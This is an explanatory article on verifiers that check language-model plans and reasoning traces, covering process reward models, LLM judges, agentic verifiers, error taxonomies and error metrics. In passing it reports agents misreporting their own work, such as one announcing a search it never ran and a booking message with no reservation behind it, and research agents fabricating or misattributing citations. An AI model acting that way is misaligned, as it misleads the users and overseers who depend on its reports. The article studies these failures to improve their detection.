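# Detecting reasoning errors in language-model plans: lightweight and deep verifiers

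## What is a verifier, and what makes one lightweight or deep?

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether a long chain of steps written by a large language model is sound. The steps might form a solution to a mathematical problem, a research report with citations, or a plan that the model will carry out with software tools. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several attempts, to stop a bad plan before an agent acts on it, and to supply the reward signal when training new models. Some verifiers return a number after one quick pass, while others open files, run tests and write out their reasons before giving a judgment.

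Verifying a plan is difficult because the plan can look right line by line and still be wrong. Suppose a model plans a conference trip. Step 1 is a return flight to Sydney, 5 to 12 December. Step 2 is a hotel room until 14 December. Step 3 gives the registration fee and credits it to the conference website. Someone reading one line at a time would probably approve all three, even though the hotel stay ends two days after the flight home and the fee came from a colleague's email.

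### Plans, steps and traces

A plan is the sequence of steps a model writes before or while doing a task, with the reasons and sources it gives for them. In *GNNVerifier*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) use a stricter form for agents with tools, in which each step pairs a sentence describing a sub-task with the tool that will carry it out. They draw the plan as a graph, with an arrow wherever one step feeds another. Some faults lie only in how the steps connect. In their example, every step reads fluently, but the plan produces two images, a poster and a chart, and passes each to the tool meant for the other.

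A trace is the full record of a run: the model's reasoning, its tool calls, what the tools returned, and the messages. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. In its example, a flight-booking agent's trace ends with a message that the flight is booked, but that message doesn't establish that a reservation exists in the airline's database.

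### The verifier as a function

In its simplest form, a verifier is a function V(x, p) = r, where x is the task, p is the candidate plan with steps s₁ to sₙ, and r is the result. The result may be a score between 0 and 1, a yes/no verdict, or a list with one entry per step. Scores can be turned into verdicts by choosing a threshold and accepting every plan that scores above it. Scores are more useful if they are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of plans scored 0.8 are correct.

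*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition of a step-by-step verifier. The verifier takes the task and the first few steps of a plan, and answers YES if the last of those steps is valid given the earlier ones, which it assumes are correct. One runs it on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The plan passes if every answer is YES; otherwise the first NO marks the first faulty step. This only works if the task and the preceding steps contain enough information to judge each step. Balcan and colleagues also point out that a plan made up entirely of valid steps may still make no progress towards the goal.

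The wrongly credited registration fee breaks the assumption, since nothing in the task or the earlier steps shows where the figure came from. To catch the error, the verifier needs a third input, e, which makes it V(x, p, e). This input is any other material the verifier can open, such as cited documents, the trace, or files an agent left behind. For many verifiers, e is empty.

### From fixed rules to agents

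The most lightweight verifiers are fixed rules. A rule compares a final answer with a reference, or runs a program against a set of tests, and returns pass or fail. Rules are fast and repeatable, but they can reject a correct answer because it is expressed differently from the reference. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, give the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes". *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that on mathematics at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers pass are correct, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general-science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. In *VerifierBench* (2026), all 36 AI agent configurations wrote their own checking programs, and these also accepted valid solutions less reliably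 than they rejected invalid ones. A more basic problem for plans is that a rule needs an answer key or a test, and an open-ended plan often has neither.

Discriminative verifiers are models trained to output a correctness score directly. An outcome reward model reads the task and the solution and returns one score for the whole solution or its final answer. A process reward model (PRM) returns a score for each step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step t as

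r_t = σ(f(x, s₁…s_t)),

where f is the trained network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The only output is the number, with no explanation attached. The plan verifier of Hao and colleagues also belongs here. A small neural network reads the plan graph and returns a plausibility score for the whole plan, a risk for each step and a risk for each link between steps. V and colleagues describe discriminative verifiers as lightweight but narrow in domain.

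An LLM judge needs no special training. A developer gives a general-purpose language model the task, the work and some grading instructions, and the model returns a grade. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x now stands for the work under judgment and C for the material supplied with it, such as a rubric, a reference answer or part of a trace. The judge cannot add to this material. If it also answers in a single pass, without writing out its reasoning, it is still a lightweight verifier, though a large general-purpose model usually costs more to run than a small trained scorer.

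Generative verifiers read the same material but write an analysis before they give a verdict. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, the model first produces a critique z from the task and the steps so far, then computes the score from the task, the steps and z. Many systems take the score from the model's next-word probabilities: exp(q_yes) / (exp(q_yes) + exp(q_no)), where q_yes and q_no are the model's raw outputs for the words "yes" and "no". Generating the critique requires extra computation for every word.

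Agentic verifiers use tools over several turns to gather evidence before they decide. You et al. describe a loop in which the verifier takes an action, such as opening a document or running a test, receives an observation, and updates its working state. It repeats this until it stops and derives a verdict from the final state. Extra calls or a vote among several judges do not qualify by themselves. Their definition includes judges that only examine one another's arguments, but here an agentic verifier must use tools.

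Two recent systems show what such verifiers read and return. The verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reads the task, the record of the run, the final answer, the workspace as the agent left it and, where available, a snapshot from before the run. It returns a certificate listing the agent's claims, the checks each claim needs, the evidence from those checks, and a verdict. Sauron, the system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), searches the trace and the final state with small queries and returns a verdict on each grading criterion, with a receipt for the evidence. In one worked example, the agent's saved report gives $1,147 for Amazon purchases but the account data in the trace gives $1,832.48, so a verifier has to compare the two to find the error.

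### Three senses of "deep"

People call a verifier deep when it uses a lot of computation to reach a verdict, when it divides the work into small parts, or when it can consult evidence beyond the text it is given. These properties are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but a verifier can be deep in one sense and shallow in another.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, varied the first two separately on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. They measured how often a verifier scored a successful run above a failed run of the same task. Averaging 16 repeated evaluations instead of using one raised that figure from 74.7% to 77.4%. Scoring three criteria separately and combining the scores gave 78.3%, against 75.2% to 76.4% for any single criterion. Both changes improved the results slightly without giving the verifier any new information about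 the run.

A check can be divided into many more parts than three criteria. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and then check every block separately. This takes many model calls. A finely divided check can also take little computation, as in the network of Hao and colleagues, which scores every step and link without generating text.

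A comparison by Sanayei and colleagues shows the value of evidence most clearly. They ran five verifiers on the same language model over 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 personal-assistant runs. Autorubric, which grades each criterion separately but reads only the agent's final response, reached an F1 of 0.65 (defined below, where 1 is the best value). Sauron, which can open both the final state and the trace, reached 0.96. An older system, Agent-as-a-Judge, can also open both but scored 0.52, so access alone is not sufficient.

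Comparisons between verifiers seldom isolate one kind of depth. Sun and colleagues took 36 Terminal-Bench tasks with a mix of passing and failing runs, and asked two verifiers built on the same model to pick a passing run. The method of Kwok and colleagues, which reads only the text of the trace, succeeded on 24. The agentic verifier succeeded on 30, counting ties for first place that included a passing run. But it also divides the work more finely and uses far more computation, so the additional evidence it gathers may not be the only reason for the six extra tasks. When it was attached to a working agent, runs were about ten times slower. An ablation in *AgentV-RL* (2026) separates the factors a little better. On two sets of mathematics problems, a structured checking procedure without tools improved substantially on the base model, and access to Python improved results further.

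### The texts behind the evidence

Much of the evidence on verifiers comes from mathematics, where experts can say with some confidence which step is wrong. For *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level, mostly open-ended problems. Most of what researchers know about wrong sources comes from research reports with citations. Evidence on whether an agent did what it reported comes from traces of agents at work, such as the Terminal-Bench and personal-assistant runs. The smallest share of the evidence comes from plans. Real planning data rarely has labels for individual faults, so Hao and colleagues had to create training errors by swapping tools and removing steps in correct plans.

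A result on one kind of text may not hold for another. A proof mostly contains what a reader needs to check it, whereas a travel plan can be consistent and still fail because of a fact outside the text, such as the hotel having closed.

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier's false-acceptance rate is the share of flawed items it passes, and its false-rejection rate is the share of sound items it flags. Its detection rate, the share of flawed items it flags, is one minus the false-acceptance rate. A verifier can make one kind of error much more often than the other. Gupta and Joshi report that on the MATH-500 problem set, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a language-model verifier had 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances.

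Precision, recall and F1 are also common measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that are flawed. Recall is the same as the detection rate when the goal is to find flaws. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges, A and B, on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The responses are not plans, but the arithmetic is the same. The table below shows the paper's counts for both judges, and the last column adds an imaginary verifier that passes everything.

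| | Judge A | Judge B | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, flagged | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| Flawed, passed (false acceptance) | 20 | 36 | 83 |
| Sound, flagged (false rejection) | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Sound, passed | 784 | 848 | 917 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Detection rate (recall) | 76% | 57% | 0% |
| Precision | 32% | 41% | undefined |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0 |

The useless verifier has the highest accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, because flawed items are so rare here that the 917 sound ones determine the result. Its F1 score does show that it is useless, but B's F1 is still slightly higher than A's, although B misses almost twice as many flawed items.

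Collot and colleagues prefer A because they recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed items judged correctly and the share of sound items judged correctly. A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.75. Their argument is convincing for their purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. For someone deciding which plans to run, however, the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, because A catches 16 more flawed items than B but raises 64 more false alarms. Balcan and colleagues argue that false acceptance is often worse, since later steps build on the error, whereas the system can try again after a false rejection.

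Published figures need careful reading because researchers disagree about which class is "positive". Barkallah and colleagues treat "contains an error" as positive, and Sanayei and colleagues treat unmet criteria as positive. Pandit and colleagues use "true positive rate" for accuracy on correct work. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) also treats correct work as positive, so its true *negative* rate is the share of flawed proofs caught. Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" for a reward given to a wrong response, which is a false acceptance, whereas a false positive in the table above would be a false rejection.

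F1 can change greatly depending on which class is treated as positive. Judge A has an F1 of 0.45 when flawed items are the positive class and 0.91 when sound items are. With sound items as the positive class, the verifier that passes everything has an F1 of 0.96. Pandit and colleagues instead report "Balanced F1", the harmonic mean of the accuracies on correct and incorrect work, which is 0.80 for judge A. The following sections therefore use false acceptance, false rejection and detection rate where possible. Precision, recall and F1 treat flawed work as the positive class unless stated otherwise.

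## What errors do plans and reasoning traces contain?

The following plan is invented. An organiser needs chairs for an event six days away and has price sheets from two suppliers. Sheet A offers chairs at $40 each with delivery in 10 days. Sheet B offers them at $46 with delivery in 4 days. A model writes:

1. Read both price sheets.
2. Look for the cheapest chairs that will arrive in time.
3. Choose supplier A, because "sheet A says 4 days".
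4. Set attendance at 250.
5. Order 200 chairs at $40 each, for $8,000.

An organiser who followed this plan would get the chairs four days after the event and be 50 short. But step 3 gives a reason and names a source, and the multiplication in step 5 is correct. A verifier has to open sheet A to catch the first error and compare step 5 with step 4 to catch the second. Researchers classify errors in many ways, but the most useful way for choosing a verifier is by what it has to compare to find them.

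### Claims credited to the wrong source

A citation can fail in several ways. The model may have invented the source, or the link may be dead. The source may be about something else, or it may cover the topic but not contain the claim. The claim may also come from a different document. Checking a citation means opening the cited document to see whether it supports the whole claim. If it doesn't, searching the other documents shows whether the model found the claim elsewhere or made it up.

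*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to deep research agents, which search the web and write cited reports. It calls a claim misattributed if the cited document doesn't support it but another document the agent retrieved does, and fabricated if none does. Which label applies can depend on how the claim is worded. In the chair plan, "Delivery takes 4 days" is misattributed, because sheet B supports it, but "Supplier A delivers in 4 days" is fabricated, because neither sheet supports it. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning over documents, has a category that fits step 3 better, called "confusion", in which a step uses information from the documents but attaches it to the wrong thing.

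Zhan and colleagues' benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 research tasks. They treat an agent's work as a loop of planning, searching and summarising. They don't count the search engine's failures, because it is outside the agent, but they count a badly chosen query as a planning error. The table shows their results for six agents. The first two columns are shares of all claims, the third is a share of the requirements in the user's request, and the last two are shares of planned actions.

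| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected requirements | Actions that depart from the request | Actions built on an earlier false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible | not visible | not visible |
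| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

No agent does best on every measure. Salesforce's agent fabricates fairly little but misattributes far more than the others. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary requests, because the researchers picked 75 of the tasks because two other agents had struggled with them and altered the remaining 25 so that they had no answer. The scoring was also automated, using a claim checker that was 95.2% accurate on FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, and 87.3% accurate on a test of scientific claims. Two people labelled 20 runs to check the parts of the pipeline without such a test, but the researchers then used those labels to refine the pipeline, so they aren't an independent check.

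Few actions in the table rest on an earlier false claim. However, Zhan and colleagues also traced chains in which one error led to another, this time including false claims that supported later claims. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that started such chains came in the first third of the run, which is a reason to check early steps before an agent builds on them.

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors in these reports to the agents that made them. They compared each faulty sentence in the final report with the material given to the agent that wrote it. If that agent had not made the mistake, they followed the supporting passage back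 to the agent that produced it and repeated the comparison until they found the source of the error.

An agent may write something its inputs don't support, rely on an input that had no citation, drop a citation it was given, or cite only some of the sources it used. In one report, the orchestrator paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and left out the citation. In another case, a researcher agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release supports the first figure but not the second, which came from other documents.

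On 20 tasks, 84.7% of the errors in reports by Nvidia's AI-Q system were traced to the orchestrator. The figures for two other systems were 52.6% and 100%. AI-Q's figure is surprising because its orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9% of sampled sentences, against 70.8% for its researcher agents. This is partly because much of what the researcher agents write never reaches the report. The method probably contributes too. It checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first mistake, so if both agents damaged a sentence, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore better read as the share of errors to which the orchestrator contributed. The automated labels also matched human ones on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

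About 31% of AI-Q's errors were unsupported statements and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which runs all its agents on one small model, 95% of errors were unsupported statements, often a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model's strength matters more here than how the system divides the work, though they didn't test this by swapping models.

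### Steps that conflict with each other

A cross-step inconsistency is a conflict between steps that may each look right alone. The simplest kind is a changed value, as when a plan lists 250 guests but orders 200 chairs for them. Two steps may also contradict each other outright, as when one relies on the venue's own tables and another hires tables because the venue has none. A step may refer to something that isn't there, such as "apply the discount from step 2" when step 2 mentions no discount. The test is whether all the steps that concern the same thing can be true together.

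Identifying a conflict between steps can require an assumption the plan never states. Steps 4 and 5 of the chair plan conflict only if every guest needs a seat. If the event were a standing reception, 200 chairs for 250 people might be a sensible order, and flagging it would be a false rejection.

An agent can also announce one action and take another, so a verifier has to compare the plan with the trace. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrote that it would call its search agent with a detailed task. The code it then ran only printed the task, so no search took place.

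TRAIL is a collection of 148 traces in which people with experience in debugging software marked every error they found. Most of the traces come from a research agent answering questions from the GAIA benchmark. The others come from a coding agent fixing bugs from SWE-bench Lite. The annotators went through each model call and tool call in order, recording the type of error, the evidence for it and how serious it was. With checking, each trace took about two hours. They found 841 errors, or 5.7 per trace, and 575 of the 1,987 recorded operations contained at least one. (A table in the paper's appendix adds up to 835 errors, but the difference is too small to matter.)

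By the count of Sanayei and colleagues, who later used TRAIL to test their verifier, there are 21 categories, which fall into three groups:

- **Reasoning:** invented facts or tool results, poor searches, misread tool output, misunderstood problems, the wrong choice of tool, badly formatted output and ignored instructions.
- **System execution:** faulty tool descriptions or settings, rate limits, refused logins, missing resources, timeouts and similar failures.
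- **Planning and coordination:** losing track of earlier context, repeating tool calls needlessly, drifting from the goal and organising sub-tasks badly.

Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%. The annotators rated about 44% of these as low-impact, such as an agent printing the first 20 characters of a list of files instead of the first 20 entries. TRAIL's total is therefore a poor measure of how often agents make errors like those in the chair plan. TRAIL also doesn't describe a separate category for conflicts between steps, and it classifies the search that never happened as choosing the wrong tool.

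The design of the study also affects the counts. Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to bring out more errors. The annotators didn't check anything outside the trace, so they could miss a claim that misrepresented a web page unless the trace contained the relevant text. The agents ran on models from early 2025, and current models may well make a different mix of errors.

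### Conclusions that do not follow

A step can cite the right source, agree with every other step, and still draw a conclusion that its premises don't support. The test is to assume the premises are true and ask whether the conclusion could still be false. If sheet B gave 4 days as a typical delivery time, the conclusion that the chairs will arrive by day 4 would fail this test, because a delivery can take longer than is typical.

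Pham and colleagues derived categories of such errors from criticisms of models' reasoning instead of starting from a fixed list. They had ten models answer questions about supplied passages. Another model then criticised the reasoning in its own words, flagging more than 30,000 steps. An algorithm grouped these criticisms into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into eight categories. Four categories concern inference. A step may reverse a relationship (for instance, by treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one), mistake what an argument claims, break a rule given in the passage, or claim more than the premises support. The other four concern the use of evidence: making unsupported claims, contradicting the text, the "confusion" described above, and overlooking evidence in the text.

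The type of error depended almost entirely on the type of task. On exam questions about the logic of a single passage, at least 98% of errors were errors of inference. On questions that required linking facts from several passages, at least 97% were errors in handling evidence. A plan that draws on several documents is more like the second type of task, so a verifier that only checks logic would probably miss most of the plan's errors.

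Human annotators then labelled every step of 437 traces. They marked 44% to 49% of steps as unfaithful to the passages on the multi-passage questions, and 29% to 31% on the exam questions. The researchers had selected traces on which three model judges disagreed, so ordinary traces may contain far fewer errors, and the difference between the two kinds of task is more informative than either rate.

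### Right answers by wrong reasoning

Errors sometimes cancel out. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and getting 12. It should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, but 12 is the right answer. Likewise, if only 200 guests came to the event, step 5 of the chair plan would have ordered the right number of chairs. Checking the outcome can't reveal such errors, so a verifier has to check the steps even when it knows the answer is right.

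Advani collected 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on school mathematics, science questions and questions that combine facts from several articles. Three language models scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. Advani called a trace flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's. The rate was highest on the questions that combined facts from several articles, at 68% on average.

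The threshold makes these figures hard to interpret. A two-step solution with one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step solution with one completely wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and doesn't. The range of 50% to 69% therefore doesn't measure either the share of correct answers that contain an error or the share that lack a valid argument. The models are also small and several generations old.

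*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) studied much stronger models and got very different results. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 difficult physics questions, for 237 solutions in total. Physicists examined most of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. Any false step counted as an error, but only 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers (16%) contained one.

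Most of those 24 errors did no harm. Eight were in a line of reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that didn't affect the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions. Part of one question asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity.

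The study covers one subject and only 24 relevant solutions, so it doesn't show that this problem has disappeared in strong models. But the 50% to 69% figure doesn't apply to language models in general.

Pham and colleagues report that 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reach the right answer. The equivalent figure for Yeadon and colleagues is 24 out of 107, or 22%. These figures measure how many flawed traces end correctly, whereas Advani's result measures how many correct answers have flawed reasoning behind them.

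Experts also find it hard to agree on where an argument goes wrong. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one. So a verifier that flags a different step from the answer key isn't necessarily wrong.

### Omissions

A plan may leave out something the user asked for, or skip a premise that its conclusion needs. Zhan and colleagues describe an agent that ignores "full-time" in a request to find jobs. In all five agents whose planning they could see, the share of requirements neglected was higher than the share of actions that departed from the request. A verifier can check for these omissions by listing what the request and each conclusion require, then looking for anything that no step covers.

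Omissions are harder to notice than other errors, as Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical or Compliant?*. They had a model explain a judgment about each of 400 moral scenarios, which combined a picture with a short text. They left some explanations intact and edited others to remove an important premise, add a contradiction or add an invented detail. Each of 800 online participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

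Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those with omissions. Compared with the 15.5% rate for intact explanations, omissions raised the rate by 24 percentage points, while the other two errors each raised it by more than 50. Confident wording made participants less critical. They reported errors in 40.5% of confident explanations and 50.4% of tentative ones.

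Six models that can read images all detected omissions less often than contradictions or invented details. Depending on the model, they detected 30% to 68% of omissions, 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details. Repeating the check didn't help much. When researchers ran it five times on each of 50 explanations with omissions, 58% of the omissions went undetected every time.

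Park and colleagues explain this by the absence of a cue. A contradiction leaves two statements on the page that can't both be true, and an invented detail is something a reader can look up. After an omission, every remaining statement may be true, so the reader has to work out what a complete explanation would contain and notice what is missing. In the chair plan, for instance, no step arranges for anyone to receive the delivery, and nothing in the five lines draws attention to that. People also tend to fill in missing premises themselves, without asking whether those premises are true.

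Some of the "missed" omissions may therefore not have been mistakes by the participants. If the missing premise was obvious, a participant could reasonably answer that the explanation contained no error. This is more likely with moral judgments, because people can disagree about which considerations an explanation needs to mention.

The wording of the prompt also strongly affects how many omissions a model detects. One model detected 31% of omissions when asked generally to look for errors, and 79% when given a description of the possible error types. It flagged 20% of intact explanations in both cases. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the model then flagged half of the intact explanations. Omissions may be easier to detect in plans, because the user's request already lists things the plan should include. This helps with a forgotten requirement like "full-time",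 but not with a missing step that the request never mentioned.

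## Why do fast binary classifiers miss these errors?

Fast classifiers pass most sound work, but also a lot of flawed work. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares five verifiers on PRMBench, a set of mathematical solutions with every step labeled. In the table below, Qwen-PRM and ReasonEval are discriminative classifiers, ThinkPRM and GenPRM are generative verifiers, and GPT-4o is an LLM judge.

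| Verifier | Sound steps passed | Flawed steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |

The two classifiers accept 69% and 79% of the flawed steps. The other three verifiers catch more, but GenPRM also rejects nearly half of the sound steps. Part of the difference may therefore come from how strict each verifier is, which a developer can change by moving the threshold. On the logic and science problems in the benchmark *LSR-Ben* (2026), PRMs and general-purpose language models were also much less accurate on flawed samples than on correct ones.

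Generating more attempts doesn't make up for false acceptances. Suppose a share p of a model's solutions are correct, and a yes/no verifier passes all of these and a share α of the wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues show that if a system picks one of the solutions that passed, the chance that it is correct approaches p / (p + (1 − p)α) as the system generates more solutions. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.69, this limit is 59%. False rejections alone don't impose such a limit, since the system can try again.

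Some reasons classifiers miss errors follow directly from their inputs and outputs, while others are explanations that experiments support to varying degrees.

### The source is missing from the input

The chair plan could have exactly the same text in a second case where sheet A does list 4 days. A scorer given only the task and the plan gets identical input in both cases, so it has to return the same score and will be wrong in one of them. More training can't fix this. At best, the scorer learns that certain kinds of claim often have the wrong source, and marks down all of them, including the sound ones.

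The nearest tests of how scorers behave when evidence is missing come from mathematics. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) made one change at a time to worked solutions or their questions, and recorded how far a PRM's score moved on a scale from 0 to 1. The score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B fell much further when the question conflicted with the solution than when the question was missing. Changing the numbers in the question so that they no longer matched the solution lowered the score by 0.85 on average, while deleting the question lowered it by only 0.07. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern across several reward models. Removing the problem statement barely changed the scores, while altering numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed them a lot.

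Both studies removed the question rather than a cited source, so the claim that PRMs would treat an unopened price sheet the same way is an inference. Deleting the question may matter so little because a worked solution usually repeats the facts it needs from the question. Plans also repeat the facts they need, and a line like "Sheet A says 4 days" reads like a fact that someone has already looked up.

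### One pass leaves no room for working

A neural network has a fixed number of layers, so a classifier can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it returns a score. If a check takes several successive calculations, they all have to fit within that limit. A verifier that generates text can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next calculation.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, August 2024) gives an early example, a word problem about how much Tim saves by replacing his $60-a-month cable package with streaming services. He pays $10 for Netflix and gets 20% off a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each. The bundle therefore costs $16, his total is $26 and he saves $34. The solution being checked treated $10 as the price of the whole bundle, so it calculated a discounted price of $8 and a saving of $42. A discriminative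 verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. A verifier that wrote out its check recalculated the bundle price, marked the step as incorrect and gave the solution 0.0015.

No sensible threshold would have rejected a solution with a score of 0.999. A surplus of correct examples in training doesn't explain the score either, because the researchers trained their classifiers on a balanced mixture of right and wrong solutions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing, because the second verifier had also learned from written explanations of errors and its score is an average over 32 separate checks. The researchers also chose the example to illustrate their method. In their other example, a mistake in simplifying an equation, the gap is much smaller, at 0.827 against 0.438.

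Classifiers might also miss contradictions between distant steps because a single pass allows only limited computation. A classifier reads the whole plan, so in principle it can compare step 2 with step 9. But that one pass has to cover every pair of steps, and a plan with n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten steps and 1,225 for fifty. This explanation is based on the architecture, not on measurements.

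### Labels made from final answers

A classifier learns from examples that someone has labelled as right or wrong. Paying people to label every step is expensive, so developers often use an automatic procedure called Monte Carlo estimation. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe their version:

1. A model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer is known, and a program splits each solution into steps.
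2. From each step, a model completes the solution eight times.
3. The step counts as correct if at least one of the eight completions reaches the known answer. Otherwise it counts as wrong.
4. The program deletes every step after the first wrong one.

The label therefore depends on whether a model can still reach the answer from that point, not on whether the step is right. Suppose a step is wrong, but the completing model repairs the mistake one time in five. The chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the procedure will usually label the step as correct. Now suppose a step is right, but the rest of the problem is so hard that only one completion in ten succeeds. The chance that all eight fail, and the step is labeled wrong, is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

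Step labels based on model-written completions are often wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that they agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the completions. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to the limits of the model writing the completions. But a stronger model isn't a complete remedy, because it can also repair more mistakes, and the largest model that Xie and colleagues tried did no better than the smallest. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71% when they had a second model discard completions that succeeded only by correcting the step in question.

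Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared PRMs with 7 billion parameters trained on labels from different sources. They tested them on ProcessBench, where a verifier has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. A PRM trained on 860,000 automatically labelled examples had a Balanced F1 score of 40.1 out of 100. One trained on the same examples with labels from a language-model judge scored 46.5, and one trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, the PRM trained on automatic labels located 12% of the errors, while the one trained on human labels located 30%.

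When the PRMs had to pick the best of eight solutions, the order reversed, and the PRM trained on automatic labels scored slightly higher than the one trained on human labels (65.9% against 64.9%). This task is scored only on the final answer, not the reasoning, so a developer who used no other test would have chosen the PRM that was worse at finding errors.

Better labels can improve a classifier greatly without changing its one-pass design. Xie and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter classifier scored 30.4 on ProcessBench when trained on raw automatic labels and 57.4 after they cleaned the labels. In the same results, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored 61.9. To train the Qwen classifier, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only examples where the automatic labels and a language-model judge agreed on the location of the error. The classifiers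 had different amounts of training data, so labels don't explain the whole range of scores, but the results suggest that the single pass is not always what limits a classifier.

Cleaning can't help with errors that never affect the final answer. If a plan credits a correct figure to the wrong document, every completion can still reach the right result, and the step will look correct each time. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem with 1,001 mathematical solutions that had the right answer but invalid reasoning, made by shuffling the steps, removing a necessary one, deleting a premise from the question, or replacing the argument with a circular one. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 93.8% of flawed solutions when the answer was wrong, but only 67.8% when it was right, and 49% when the answer was right but a step was missing. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues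 found that existing PRMs often give their lowest score in a solution to the step that states the final answer, which suggests that these PRMs partly judge the outcome.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, also miss these errors. Sun, Yeo and colleagues gave nine of them the same flawed solutions. The best, Claude Fable 5, graded 17% of the solutions as flawless, and GPT-5 graded 48% as flawless. People did little better than chance at detecting the missing steps, so some of these apparent misses may reflect disagreement about how much a solution has to spell out.

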